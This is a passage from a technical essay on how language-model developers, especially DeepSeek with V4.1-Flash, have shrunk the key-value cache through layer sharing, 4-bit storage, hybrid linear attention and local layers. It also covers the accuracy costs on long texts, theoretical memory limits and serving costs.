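A 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values, too few to represent both large and small numbers accurately. DeepSeek therefore stores an 8-bit scale with every 16 numbers in a cache entry, and the chip multiplies the numbers by this scale when it reads them. The indexer keys use MXFP4, a standard 4-bit format with one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers.

| Part of the cache | 4-bit numbers | Scales | Total |
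|---|---|---|---|
| Main entry, 512 numbers | 256 bytes | 32 bytes | 288 bytes |
| Indexer key, 128 numbers | 64 bytes | 4 bytes | 68 bytes |
| Both | 320 bytes | 36 bytes | 356 bytes |

The three encoder caches each add half an entry per token, and the decoder cache adds a full one:

(3 × ½ + 1) × 356 = 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token

The cache for a million-token text then needs 0.89 GB, plus the small windows of recent tokens. At 16 bits per number, the same design would store 3,200 bytes per token, which matches the 3.125 KiB that Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives for the model.

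V4.1-Flash's cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, or two halvings. Sharing between layers accounts for 1.1 of them, after subtracting the increase from DeepSeek merging fewer tokens. The 4-bit format accounts for the other 0.9.

The reference model has twice as many layers as V4.1-Flash. If it also had twice as many caches, it would store 1,780 bytes per token, which is 10.5 halvings less than with multi-head attention. About 1.8 of those halvings come from storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. DeepSeek reports a 437-fold reduction compared with its first large model.

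DeepSeek trained the model with 4-bit entries during post-training, the stage after its main training on text, to limit the loss from rounding. The chip converts the main entries back to higher precision before it computes attention. The 4-bit format therefore saves memory but not computation, and it works even on chips that can't calculate in 4 bits. DeepSeek kept the windows of recent tokens in 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

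Other engineers have applied 4-bit storage to latent attention. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) reduces the cache of DeepSeek-R1 from 70,272 to 21,960 bytes per token, and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 27,648 to 9,072. The caches shrink a little over threefold rather than fourfold because the format also stores scales and a correction for the position numbers. Compared with 8-bit storage, they shrink only about 1.5- to 1.6-fold.

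### The further saving on disk

Companies often keep a cache after the model finishes its answer. If the user continues the conversation, or another request begins with the same text, the model can load the stored cache instead of processing that text again. DeepSeek keeps these caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. V4.1-Flash needs an eighth as much of this storage as V4-Flash, although its working cache shrank only to a quarter of V4-Flash's.

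The additional factor of two comes from the windows of recent tokens. These windows are small while the model is writing, but V4's software saved a copy at the end of every prompt and every answer. In long conversations with short turns, these copies took up nearly half of the stored cache. Users mostly needed them within minutes, so V4.1-Flash's software now keeps them briefly in the servers' ordinary memory instead of writing them to the drives.

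If a window is missing when the user returns, the model has to compute it again. Computing it exactly takes a lot of processing because each layer's window depends on the 128 tokens before it in the layer below, which in turn depend on earlier tokens. V4-Flash has 43 layers, so it would have to process 43 × 128 = 5,504 tokens. V4.1-Flash processes only the last 128, which gives an approximate result. DeepSeek found that this barely affected answer quality.

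Like paging, this reduces storage through better management without shrinking the cache that the model uses during decoding. The reduction to an eighth should therefore not count as three halvings in bytes per token.

### Replacing attention layers with a fixed-size memory

DeepSeek kept some form of growing cache in almost every V4 layer. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and Alibaba's Qwen team removed it from about three quarters of their models' layers. The layers without a growing cache use linear attention, which keeps one fixed-size matrix per head instead of a list of keys and values. The remaining layers use ordinary, latent or sparse attention, so engineers call these models hybrids.

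In the simplest form of linear attention, the layer multiplies each new key by its value to make a matrix, and adds this to a running matrix called the state. Multiplying the state by a query returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Because everything accumulates in the same matrix, old and new information start to interfere with each other.

Gated DeltaNet, the version that Qwen uses, corrects the state instead of only adding to it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives the update for a token with key k, value v and query q:

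1. Fade the old state: S′ = αS
2. Compare the new value with what the state returns for this key: e = v − S′ᵀk
3. Write the difference: S = S′ + βkeᵀ
4. Read the output: y = Sᵀq

The layer computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the state already returns the right value for a key, e is zero and nothing changes. If it returns an outdated value and β is close to 1, the new value replaces it almost completely. For example, if a document gives a meeting time as three o'clock and later changes it to four, the layer can overwrite the old time instead of mixing the two.

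Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, has a separate α for each row of the state, so it can forget some information quickly and keep the rest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares it with Gated DeltaNet in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

The state in Kimi K3 has 128 × 128 numbers per head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. With 64 such heads, a layer of the reference model would hold 2.1 MB at 2 bytes per number. A GQA-8 layer reaches that size after 512 tokens and a latent layer after about 1,800, so the fixed-size state saves no memory on very short texts. At 100,000 tokens, the GQA-8 layer holds 410 MB, almost 200 times as much.

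Hybrids keep some attention layers for looking up exact details, because the state can't hold everything in a long text. The saving depends mainly on how many attention layers they keep. If a quarter of the layers keep a cache, the cache shrinks fourfold, or by two halvings. The reference model with GQA-8 would go from 327,680 to 81,920 bytes per token if it kept a cache in only 20 layers. With latent attention in those 20 layers, it would store 23,040 bytes per token.

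### What the hybrids save

Raschka lists cache sizes at 16 bits per number for most recent models with a published architecture. The table converts some of them to bytes.

| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Layers with a fixed-size memory | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 61 | 0 | 70,272 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, February 2026 | 15 | 45 | 30,720 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 12 | 48 | 12,288 |
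| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 24 | 69 | 27,648 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash, August 2026 | 7 | 35 | 8,064 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026 | 12 | 36 | 24,576 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Kimi describes as a first for an open model. It has 93 attention layers, about 50% more than K2.5, but its cache is 2.5 times smaller because only 24 of them use latent attention and the other 69 use linear attention. With latent attention in all 93 layers, it would store 107,136 bytes per token, so the linear layers reduce the cache by 1.95 halvings. Nvidia's Nemotron models instead use Mamba-2, which, like linear attention, has a fixed-size memory.

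Developers disagree about how many attention layers a model needs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says three teams independently found that three linear layers for each attention layer works best. It says a ratio of one to one wastes memory and seven to one loses recall. But Ling 3.0 Flash uses five to one, and a larger Ling model from October uses seven to one, with 63 linear layers and 9 latent attention layers. The larger model has 560 billion parameters but stores only about 10,400 bytes per token.

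The Qwen team tested its choice by training three models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are used per token. One had full attention in all 28 layers. The other two kept full attention in every fourth layer and used either Gated DeltaNet or a sliding window of 128 tokens in the rest. The two models with smaller caches scored higher on average across nine tests, with 53.8 per cent for the DeltaNet model and 51.2 for the sliding-window model, against 49.9 for full attention. However, the tests mostly have short questions, so they are weak evidence about recall from long documents, and the team notes that the results don't isolate the cause of each improvement.

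Hybrids can also save on their remaining attention layers, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next does with Qwen Sparse Attention. Its indexer averages the keys in each block of 4 tokens, scores the averages, and selects up to 512 blocks. Like DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the method reduces reading and arithmetic but not the size of the main cache. At one million tokens, attention in these layers ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decoding. The gain for the whole model is smaller because only 12 of its 48 layers use sparse attention.

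Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 released in November, likewise added DeepSeek's sparse attention to its 24 latent layers. The model reads less of its cache at each step, but the indexer keys increased the cache from 27,648 to 33,792 bytes per token.

The savings in hybrids and in V4.1-Flash may be hard to combine. Sharing between layers works best when neighbouring layers attend to the same tokens, but in Qwen's models three DeltaNet layers separate one attention layer from the next. When the team made pairs of attention layers share their selections, the estimated indexing time halved, but scores on a long-text test fell below those of full attention. Averaging the indexer's keys cut the estimated time to a quarter, and scores matched those of full attention.

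### Local layers

A simpler way to limit the cache is to restrict most layers to a window of the latest few hundred or few thousand tokens. These local layers can delete older entries, so their caches stop growing once the window is full. Information from further back can still reach them through the layers that attend to the whole text. Local layers use the same keys, values and softmax as ordinary attention, whereas linear attention needs a different calculation and its own software.

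Published cache sizes often hide this saving. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 has 39 local layers with a window of 128 tokens and 9 global layers, which read the whole text. Raschka lists it at 217.5 KiB, or 222,720 bytes per token, which counts everything that a new token adds to any layer. But the local layers delete an old entry for each new one. Only the global layers keep growing, and each of these has four sets of keys with 192 numbers and values with 128:

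9 × 4 × (192 + 128) × 2 = 23,040 bytes per token

By this count, MiMo-V2.5's cache grows more slowly than Kimi K3's, although MiMo-V2.5's listed figure is eight times as large. The growing part is the better measure for long texts, but the windows also matter in short conversations.

### Which designs did others adopt?

Local layers have spread furthest among these methods. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka's September 2026 count of 101 models with published architectures, lists 27 that mix local and global layers, including models from Meta, Google and Xiaomi. Another 15 use linear attention in some layers, and 7 use Mamba or similar layers. The count includes small and older models and leaves out models with unpublished designs, so it measures how popular a method is among open developers, not how many people use it.

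Many models also use DeepSeek's earlier designs. The count includes 24 with latent attention or a close variant and six with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Four of those six are from Zhipu's GLM-5 series and one is from Tencent. Mistral and Moonshot followed in October and November.

Merging tokens has spread more slowly. Only two models in the September count used V4's kinds of attention, and both were DeepSeek's. In November, Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which uses heavily compressed attention in 37 of its 43 layers and latent attention with DeepSeek's indexer in the other 6. Its cache takes about 8,700 bytes per token at 16 bits per number. The 37 compressed layers account for only about 300 of those bytes, and the other 6 layers account for the rest.

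The same limit applies to more extreme compression. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that merges 8 tokens into a summary and then merges 128 summaries into one, which shrinks the growing part of a layer's cache 1,024-fold. But if a quarter of the layers keep full attention, merging 8 tokens in the other layers leaves 34.4 per cent of the model's original cache, and merging 1,024 leaves 25.1 per cent. The 128-fold second merge therefore shrinks the model's total cache by only 27 per cent.

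Other developers also share caches between layers. Google did so in the smallest Gemma 4 models in April 2026, before V4.1-Flash appeared. In one of them, the first 15 layers produce the cache and the other 20 reuse it. Mistral's trillion-parameter model from October also shares keys and values between some of its layers. However, no other developer's model in Raschka's gallery combines sharing with merged tokens and 4-bit storage, as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash does.

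Sharing cached keys and values has become useful for models that run the same layers more than once to do more computation without adding parameters. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November, runs its 12 middle layers three times and stores a separate cache for each pass, so its 24 distinct layers need as much cache as 48. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, announced three days later, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. On the second pass, these layers reuse the keys and values selected on the first and add only a window of 128 recent tokens. The part of the cache that grows with context length therefore stays at about 95,000 bytes per token, the same as in GLM-5.2, which runs each layer once.

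## Do smaller caches cost accuracy, and is there a floor?

Models with smaller or sparser caches lose little accuracy on short tasks, but several tests have found large losses when a model has to find details in a long text or work through a long task. Accuracy depends as much on which text the model keeps or reads as on how much. In theory, exact recall of arbitrary text needs a cache that grows with the text, but ordinary text may need much less. The more immediate limit is financial, because once the chip spends most of its time on other work, a smaller cache hardly lowers the cost of an answer.

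### What short tests miss

Developers usually report that cache savings leave quality unchanged, but many of their tests are too short to show a loss. *COBS* (2026) compares full attention with five kinds of sparse attention on seven tests of common sense and knowledge. All six models averaged between 38.0 and 38.6 per cent. Similar scores are expected on these tests because the questions are only tens to hundreds of tokens long, so a sparse model attends to almost all of the text.

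Results can be very different on longer texts. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on the same data, including one with Native Sparse Attention, DeepSeek's three-branch design. The models scored about the same on common-sense questions. On RULER, which tests how well models find and combine details in long texts, full attention scored 34.7 per cent at 128,000 tokens and Native Sparse Attention only 19.2. The researchers were promoting a rival design, which scored 32.2, and they may have tuned it more carefully, but the gap between full attention and Native Sparse Attention is still large.

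Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite on LongBench, where their sparse model beat full attention. Text length may explain part of the difference. The 14 LongBench tasks in Hwang's *LOCKS* (2026) average about 11,000 tokens. A model that reads 2,560 tokens at each step covers almost a quarter of a text that long, but only 2 per cent of a 128,000-token text.

Testing on easy problems can also hide losses. Hwang limited how many earlier tokens a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters could read at each step. With 64 tokens, chosen by computing every attention score exactly, the model solved 56 per cent of the mathematics problems in MATH-500 but none of the harder ones from the 2026 AIME competition. With 512 tokens, the model did as well on AIME using Hwang's selection method as it did with full attention, but it still solved none of the problems using Quest, an older method.

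The share of attention weight that a method preserves is also a poor guide to quality. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* notes that nearby text and the first few tokens receive much of the weight, but a model that reads only those is bad at retrieval.

Some loss of accuracy can be worth accepting. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, 2025) tested six methods of skipping tokens in models trained with full attention, on nine tasks and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Larger models with sparse attention did better than smaller models with full attention that used the same computing resources. A developer can therefore use part of the saving to run a larger model to make up for the lost quality, and still keep the rest.

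### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, gives the most detailed account of a failed saving. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined linear and full attention. For M2, released in October 2025, the company returned to full attention in every layer, with eight sets of keys and values.

The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and LongBench. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. The engineers developed new measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But they didn't know whether those measures would still predict real performance in even larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a lot of computing, because harder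 tasks need much larger experiments before a difference can be distinguished from chance.

MiniMax also found the software for linear attention immature. Linear attention should theoretically need less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but it was more sensitive to low-precision storage, and the engineers still had to make it work well with cache reuse between requests.

The engineers also tried local layers for M2. They started from models with full attention and continued training them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the results below. The first four rows are from before the models were trained to follow instructions, and the last three are from after.

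| Test | Full attention | With local layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |

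The local layers did not hurt performance on exam questions or at 32,000 tokens, but they hurt it considerably on longer texts and on most of the agent tasks. MiniMax would have benefited from a cheaper model, so its negative result is more convincing than a developer's report that nothing was lost.

Converting an already trained model may have been part of the problem. MiniMax found that the heads that look up details anywhere in the text form early in training and change little afterward. Leaving these heads with full attention would help, but the engineers couldn't identify them all. Similarly, according to *GLM-5*, when Zhipu alternated full and local layers in a fixed pattern in a 9-billion-parameter model, the model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell by 30 points. Searching for the layers that most needed full attention avoided much of the loss.

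Xiaomi had more success with local layers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a learned adjustment that lets a head give little or no weight to any token when nothing in its window is relevant. With this adjustment, Xiaomi's hybrids matched or beat full attention. MiniMax had tried a related technique without success, so the performance of local layers seems to depend heavily on how developers train and place them.

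### What MiniMax did next

MiniMax returned to efficient attention in June 2026 with its M3 model, but this time the model reads less of the cache instead of storing less. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each layer stores the keys and values of the whole text, and an indexer selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each group of heads to read. A head can therefore skip a passage at one step and read it at the next, which a local layer can't do once the passage has left its window.

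Lai and colleagues tested the design in models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. On RULER at 32,000 tokens, the model with full attention scored 75.0 per cent, one with sparse attention from the start scored 77.5, and one converted to sparse attention scored 75.7. After extra training on long texts, the converted model also matched full attention at 128,000 tokens, with 72.1 per cent against 72.0. On HELMET, another collection of long-text tasks, the converted model scored 45.9 and full attention 46.5. Its largest loss was 2.1 points, on tasks that involve ranking or using retrieved documents, and the researchers say the remaining retrieval gap needs further work.

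These results are much better than those for local layers. But for agent tasks, the researchers report only how well the models predicted text from the tasks, not how many they completed. MiniMax's models with local layers had done worse at completing tasks, and the new comparison could miss a similar loss. The test models were also less than half the size of M2.

### Long agent tasks

Agents work through many steps and call tools such as search engines or code interpreters, so it is hard to know in advance which parts of the text they will need. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites the SCBench benchmark, where methods whose memory grows more slowly than the text could get worse over several turns.

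*AgentKV* (2026) compares its method of deleting cache entries with two others on tool-use tasks. The method's advantage was largest and most consistent on tasks with several turns in which older instructions and tool results remained relevant. Differences were smaller or unclear on airline customer service tasks, where many turns needed only the latest request and tool result.

A model can fail a task if the software deletes the description of a tool that the model needs. In the benchmark that *TRACE* (2026) studies, tool descriptions make up 79 to 92 per cent of the text at the start of the prompt, but each turn uses only a few tools. The paper's method therefore predicts which tools a turn will need and limits how much it deletes according to the risk of error.

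All of these methods delete entries from models trained with a complete cache. That makes them a harsher test than DeepSeek's sparse attention, which keeps every token available, or DeepSeek-V4, which was trained with merged entries.

### DeepSeek's warning about V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash while using a quarter of the cache. But V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters and newer training data, so the comparison doesn't show how the compression itself affected accuracy. For the base model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes only one long-text benchmark, LongBench-V2.

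The company saw no systematic loss in its own tests but warns that "no finite test suite can cover every extreme input and deployment condition". It names two possible causes of failure in untested boundary cases.

Selection errors could make the model miss a relevant passage. In the decoder, the later layers search only the candidates that an earlier layer picked, so if that layer leaves out a passage in a million-token text, the later layers can't find it.

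The other possible cause is that the restored state is approximate. When the model rebuilds a missing window of recent tokens, the result depends on where the stored text ended, so the same conversation can produce slightly different caches. DeepSeek plans to test both problems further and will monitor real use.

### How much memory exact recall needs

Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove that no method can reproduce attention for every possible input with a cache that grows more slowly than the text. For n tokens with keys and values of d numbers each:

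memory ≥ constant × n × d bits

The proof uses the cache to store a table of random zeros and ones with n rows and d columns. Each row becomes the value of one token, and the tokens' keys are almost perpendicular to each other. A long query vector in the direction of one key then gives that token a much higher score than all the others. With 100,000 tokens and the settings in the proof, softmax gives that token at least 99.9 per cent of the weight. The output is almost exactly the token's row, so the row's zeros and ones can be read from the output.

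Because the same procedure works for every row, the cache must contain the whole table. Random data can't be compressed, so the memory must grow in proportion to n × d. This holds even if the output only has to be approximately right and the method may fail one time in ten.

The theorem assumes that keys and values can take any form and that any query may come next. The keys must also be long enough to fit n almost perpendicular directions, so d must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Haris and Onak show that sparsity alone doesn't remove the bound. Even if each query needs only a few tokens, the cache has to keep every token when nobody can predict which ones will be needed.

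This bound rules out a cache that stops growing, but it leaves a lot of room for smaller entries because it is stated in bits, with an unspecified constant. At one bit per number, an entry of 512 numbers would take 64 bytes, compared with 288 bytes for a main entry in V4.1-Flash.

*VestigeKV* (2026) points out that rotary position encoding gives the same content a different key at every position. No two cache entries are identical, so merging them without error saves no memory, and designs that merge tokens, such as DeepSeek-V4, must accept some approximation.

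Linear attention has a stricter limit because its memory has a fixed size. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) cites a proof that models with only this kind of memory can't do some exact lookups that attention can. Adding a single attention layer, or letting the model search the original text, restores the ability. This supports keeping some attention layers in hybrid models, as their developers do.

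### Why ordinary text may need less

The random values in the proof can't all occur in a real model. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) explains that a model computes its keys and values from the tokens, so the text determines the entire cache. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, 18 bits are enough to identify any token, but the proof would need 512 random bits per token for values of 512 numbers.

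At 18 bits per token, a text of 100,000 tokens fits into 225 KB, while the reference model's multi-head cache for it takes 262 GB. The cache mainly saves computation, since a model could delete it and rebuild it from the text by repeating the prefill. The information in the text sets a floor of only about 2 bytes per token, far less than any practical design uses.

Compression methods can also do much better when they know the likely future queries. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compares methods with and without this knowledge. When attention can pick out single tokens, a method that doesn't know the likely queries can't guarantee a smaller error than keeping a random sample of the tokens, however redundant the cache is.

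For example, a long report may contain a few important figures among pages of routine text. If most queries concern those figures, a small cache can serve them well. A telephone directory is harder to compress, because someone may ask for any number in it. Haverbeck and colleagues give similar cases in mathematical form. Their result may also explain why models perform better when developers train them with the compressed cache, since training can adapt the compression to the model's usual queries.

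*WildCat* (2026) finds that, for a particular model and task, a cache of nearly constant size can approximate attention closely. Passwords, serial numbers and unfamiliar computer code have less redundancy, so a model that must repeat them exactly gains less from compressing its cache.

### How far each size factor can still fall

Some of the factors that determine cache size have a smallest possible value, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is already close to several of them.

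| Factor | V4.1-Flash | Smallest value | Halvings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that store a cache | 4 of 40 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Entries per token in each cache | ½ or 1 | No fixed limit | Open |
| Sets of keys and values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Numbers per main entry | 512 | No fixed limit | Open |
| Bits per number | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Attention heads can share keys and values only until all of them use a single set. Multi-query attention reached this limit in 2019, achieving all six halvings of the cache that sharing allows in the reference model. DeepSeek's newer designs also use one vector as both key and value, which is another step that developers can take only once.

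The most that layers can share is a single cache for the whole model. V4.1-Flash has four caches. One stores a full entry per token and the other three store half an entry each, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Keeping only the full one would reduce the total to one entry, or by 1.3 halvings. A model without any growing cache would have to rely on fixed-size memories or local windows, and would lose exact recall of older text.

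Going from 4 bits per number to 1 would give at most two more halvings. The practical gain would be smaller because the format also stores scales. Even 4 bits are too few for the windows of recent tokens, which DeepSeek keeps in 8 bits.

If V4.1-Flash reached both limits, it would store one main entry and one indexer key per token, 640 numbers in total. At 1 bit each, these would take 80 bytes, and the current scales would add 36 bytes. The cache would shrink from 890 to 116 bytes per token, or by 2.9 halvings. Any further saving would require shorter entries or merging more tokens.

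Cache entries have no fixed minimum length, but shortening them reduces quality, as Wang, Xie and Ji found when they shortened the latent vectors of a converted model.

Merging more tokens into one entry eventually makes exact recall impossible. A merged entry in DeepSeek-V4 has about 4,600 bits, and 128 random tokens need about 2,300, so in principle one entry could identify them all. The same entry would have a quarter of the bits needed for 1,024 random tokens. Entries in other layers could hold some of the rest, and ordinary text needs fewer bits because it is partly predictable.

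### When a smaller cache stops saving money

Singh's calculations showed that reading the model's weights limits the speed-up from a smaller cache. Hwang measured a similar limit for sparse attention in a 9-billion-parameter model with a text of 512,000 tokens. Attention read 2,048 tokens at each step, plus short summaries of the rest, but the time per step fell only from 18.0 to 10.1 milliseconds.

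Suppose the reference model has 140 GB of weights, like Llama-3-70B, and serves 32 users with 100,000 tokens each. At every decoding step, the chips read the weights once for everyone, or 4.4 GB per user, and each user's cache separately. If cost is proportional to the data read and the model reads the whole cache, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Cache read per user | Weights read per user | Total | Cache's share of cost |
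|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 262.1 GB | 4.4 GB | 266.5 GB | 98 per cent |
| GQA-8 | 32.8 GB | 4.4 GB | 37.1 GB | 88 per cent |
| Latent attention | 9.2 GB | 4.4 GB | 13.6 GB | 68 per cent |
| V4.1-Flash's design | 0.2 GB | 4.4 GB | 4.6 GB | 4 per cent |

Replacing multi-head attention with GQA-8 makes the cache 8 times smaller and cuts the cost 7.2-fold. Going from latent attention to V4.1-Flash's design makes the cache 52 times smaller but cuts the cost only 3-fold. After that, halving the cache again would cut the cost by only 2 per cent, and removing it completely would cut the cost by 4 per cent.

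A smaller cache can also save money by making room for more users, who then share the cost of reading the weights. With 295 users, reading the weights comes to 0.5 GB per user. The users' caches would take up 9.7 TB with GQA-8, more than 120 H100 chips can hold, but only 53 GB with V4.1-Flash's design. With that design, the cache's share of the cost would rise to 27 per cent, and halving the cache again would save about 14 per cent. Beyond roughly 295 users, the arithmetic for the weights takes longer than reading them, so adding more users no longer makes that part of the work cheaper.

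Longer texts also raise the cache's share of the cost. With 32 users and a million tokens each, the cache would account for 29 per cent of the cost under V4.1-Flash's design, and halving it once more would again save about 14 per cent.

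## Did each step save less than the one before?

Cache savings did not shrink steadily from one design to the next. Grouped-query attention cut the reference model's cache by 3 halvings in 2023, and latent attention cut it by another 1.8 in 2024. The sparse designs of 2025 made the cache slightly larger, so DeepSeek's memory savings seemed to have run out by the end of that year, but its two designs of 2026 saved another 3.8 halvings between them. The answer also depends on whether multi-query attention, which saved 6 halvings in 2019, counts as a full success. If it does, no later design saved nearly as much.

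### Rules for the comparison

Each design below is applied to the reference model, with multi-head attention as the starting point and savings counted in halvings. Each date is the month when researchers published the design or a company first released a model that used it.

Storing a cache in fewer bits shrinks it under any design, so the first table uses 2 bytes per number. Raschka's *kv cache calculations* does the same for models from many companies, and counts only the part of the cache that grows with the text. By his count, DeepSeek-V3 stores 70,272 bytes per token and V4.1-Flash stores 3,200, a 22-fold difference. The difference rises to 79-fold if V3's 16-bit figure is compared with the 890 bytes per token that V4.1-Flash actually stores, because that comparison also includes the savings from 4-bit storage.

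The size of each saving also depends on which earlier design it is measured against. vLLM reports a twofold saving in DeepSeek-V4 from using one vector as both key and value. Latent attention already did this during decoding, so compared with V3.2 the main entry shrinks only from 576 numbers to 512. Adding the full twofold saving to those of latent attention would count it twice.

No exchange rate converts points on a test into halvings, so the table notes quality without adjusting the savings for it.

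### Savings on the reference model

| Design | Date | Bytes per token | Halvings below multi-head attention | Change | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | June 2017 | 2,621,440 | 0 | | Baseline |
| Multi-query | November 2019 | 40,960 | 6.0 | +6.0 | Small losses, sometimes unstable training |
| GQA-8 | May 2023 | 327,680 | 3.0 | −3.0 from multi-query | Close to multi-head |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | 92,160 | 4.8 | +1.8 from GQA-8 | Close to GQA-8 with suitable training |
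| Native Sparse Attention | February 2025 | 348,160 | 2.9 | −0.1 from GQA-8 | Conflicting results on long texts |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | 112,640 | 4.5 | −0.3 from latent | Close to latent attention |
| Hybrid with latent attention in a quarter of its layers | October 2025 | 23,040 | 6.8 | +2.0 from latent | Disputed for multi-step reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4's design | April 2026 | 13,120 | 7.6 | +3.1 from DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Known only from whole models |
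| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's design | September 2026 | 6,400 | 8.7 | +1.0 from V4 | Known only from whole models |

After multi-head attention, the savings shrank through the two sparse designs of 2025, as fishing-out predicts, but rose again with V4. Grouped-query attention saved 3 halvings, latent attention saved 1.8, and sparse attention saved none. V4 then saved 3.1, slightly more than grouped-query attention had.

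The hybrid row makes it look less like savings paused in 2025. Moonshot's Kimi Linear combined linear and latent attention that October, which shrinks the reference model's cache by 2 more halvings than latent attention alone. DeepSeek kept attention in every layer, so a record of only its models misses this saving.

The evidence on quality is weakest for the largest recent savings. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2 on most tests despite having fewer parameters, but DeepSeek also changed the training data, the optimiser and other parts of the architecture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, against 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, so one might expect a larger gain on long texts, but the scores don't show whether the smaller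 cache held it back.

### From 389,120 bytes to 890

DeepSeek's models can be compared in more detail, because the company has published their dimensions since its first large model, here called V1. The next table gives each model's cache as stored, at 16 bits per number up to V3, and splits each saving between the four factors of cache size. All columns from "Caches" onwards are in halvings, and a minus sign means the cache grew. Because of rounding, some rows and columns don't add up exactly.

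| Model | Date | Bytes per token | Caches | Entries per token | Numbers per entry | Number format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | November 2023 | 389,120 | | | | | |
| V2 | May 2024 | 69,120 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 70,272 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| V3.2 | September 2025 | about 48,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | about 3,500 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
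| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 890 | 3.4 | −2.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| All steps | | | 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

"Caches" counts the separate caches that grow with the text, so it falls both when a model has fewer layers and when layers share a cache. V1 had 95 such caches, one for each layer, and V4.1-Flash has four.

The total of 8.8 halvings is a 437-fold reduction. If every model stored its cache at 16 bits per number, the reduction would be 122-fold. V4.1-Flash also has only 40 layers, and a shallower model has a smaller cache under any design. At equal depth and precision, the reduction is 51-fold, or 5.7 halvings. This part comes from changes to attention itself, and it matches the difference between GQA-8 and V4.1-Flash's design on the reference model.

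The 437-fold figure also leaves out the saving from grouped-query attention, because V1 already used it. If V1 had stored separate keys and values for each of its 64 heads, it would have needed 3.1 MB per token, and the total reduction would be about 3,500-fold.

DeepSeek averaged 3.1 halvings a year from November 2023 to September 2026, but the pace was uneven:

- From V1 to V2, it saved 2.5 halvings in six months, a rate of 5 a year.
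- From V2 to V3.2, it saved 0.5 halvings in 16 months, a rate of 0.4 a year.
- From V3.2 to V4.1-Flash, it saved 5.8 halvings in 12 months.

The first rate overstates progress because it leaves out all the research before V1. The second would be negative without the change in number format. V3 could also have used 8-bit storage, which would have cut its cache to about 40,000 bytes per token, less than V3.2's.

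The number format can also change which year a saving is counted in. The 93.3 per cent cut that DeepSeek announced for V2 corresponds to about 6 bits per number. If the table used that cut, V2's saving would rise from 2.5 to 3.9 halvings and the cache would then grow by 0.9 doublings between V2 and V3.2, but the 437-fold total would not change.

How the savings divide between the two 2026 models depends on which version of V4 represents its generation. With V4-Pro in place of V4-Flash, the savings are 3.3 and 2.5 halvings instead of 3.8 and 2.0. V4-Pro is a reasonable choice because DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1-Flash would answer requests for both older models until a larger V4.1 model arrived.

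### Did each factor run dry while others opened up?

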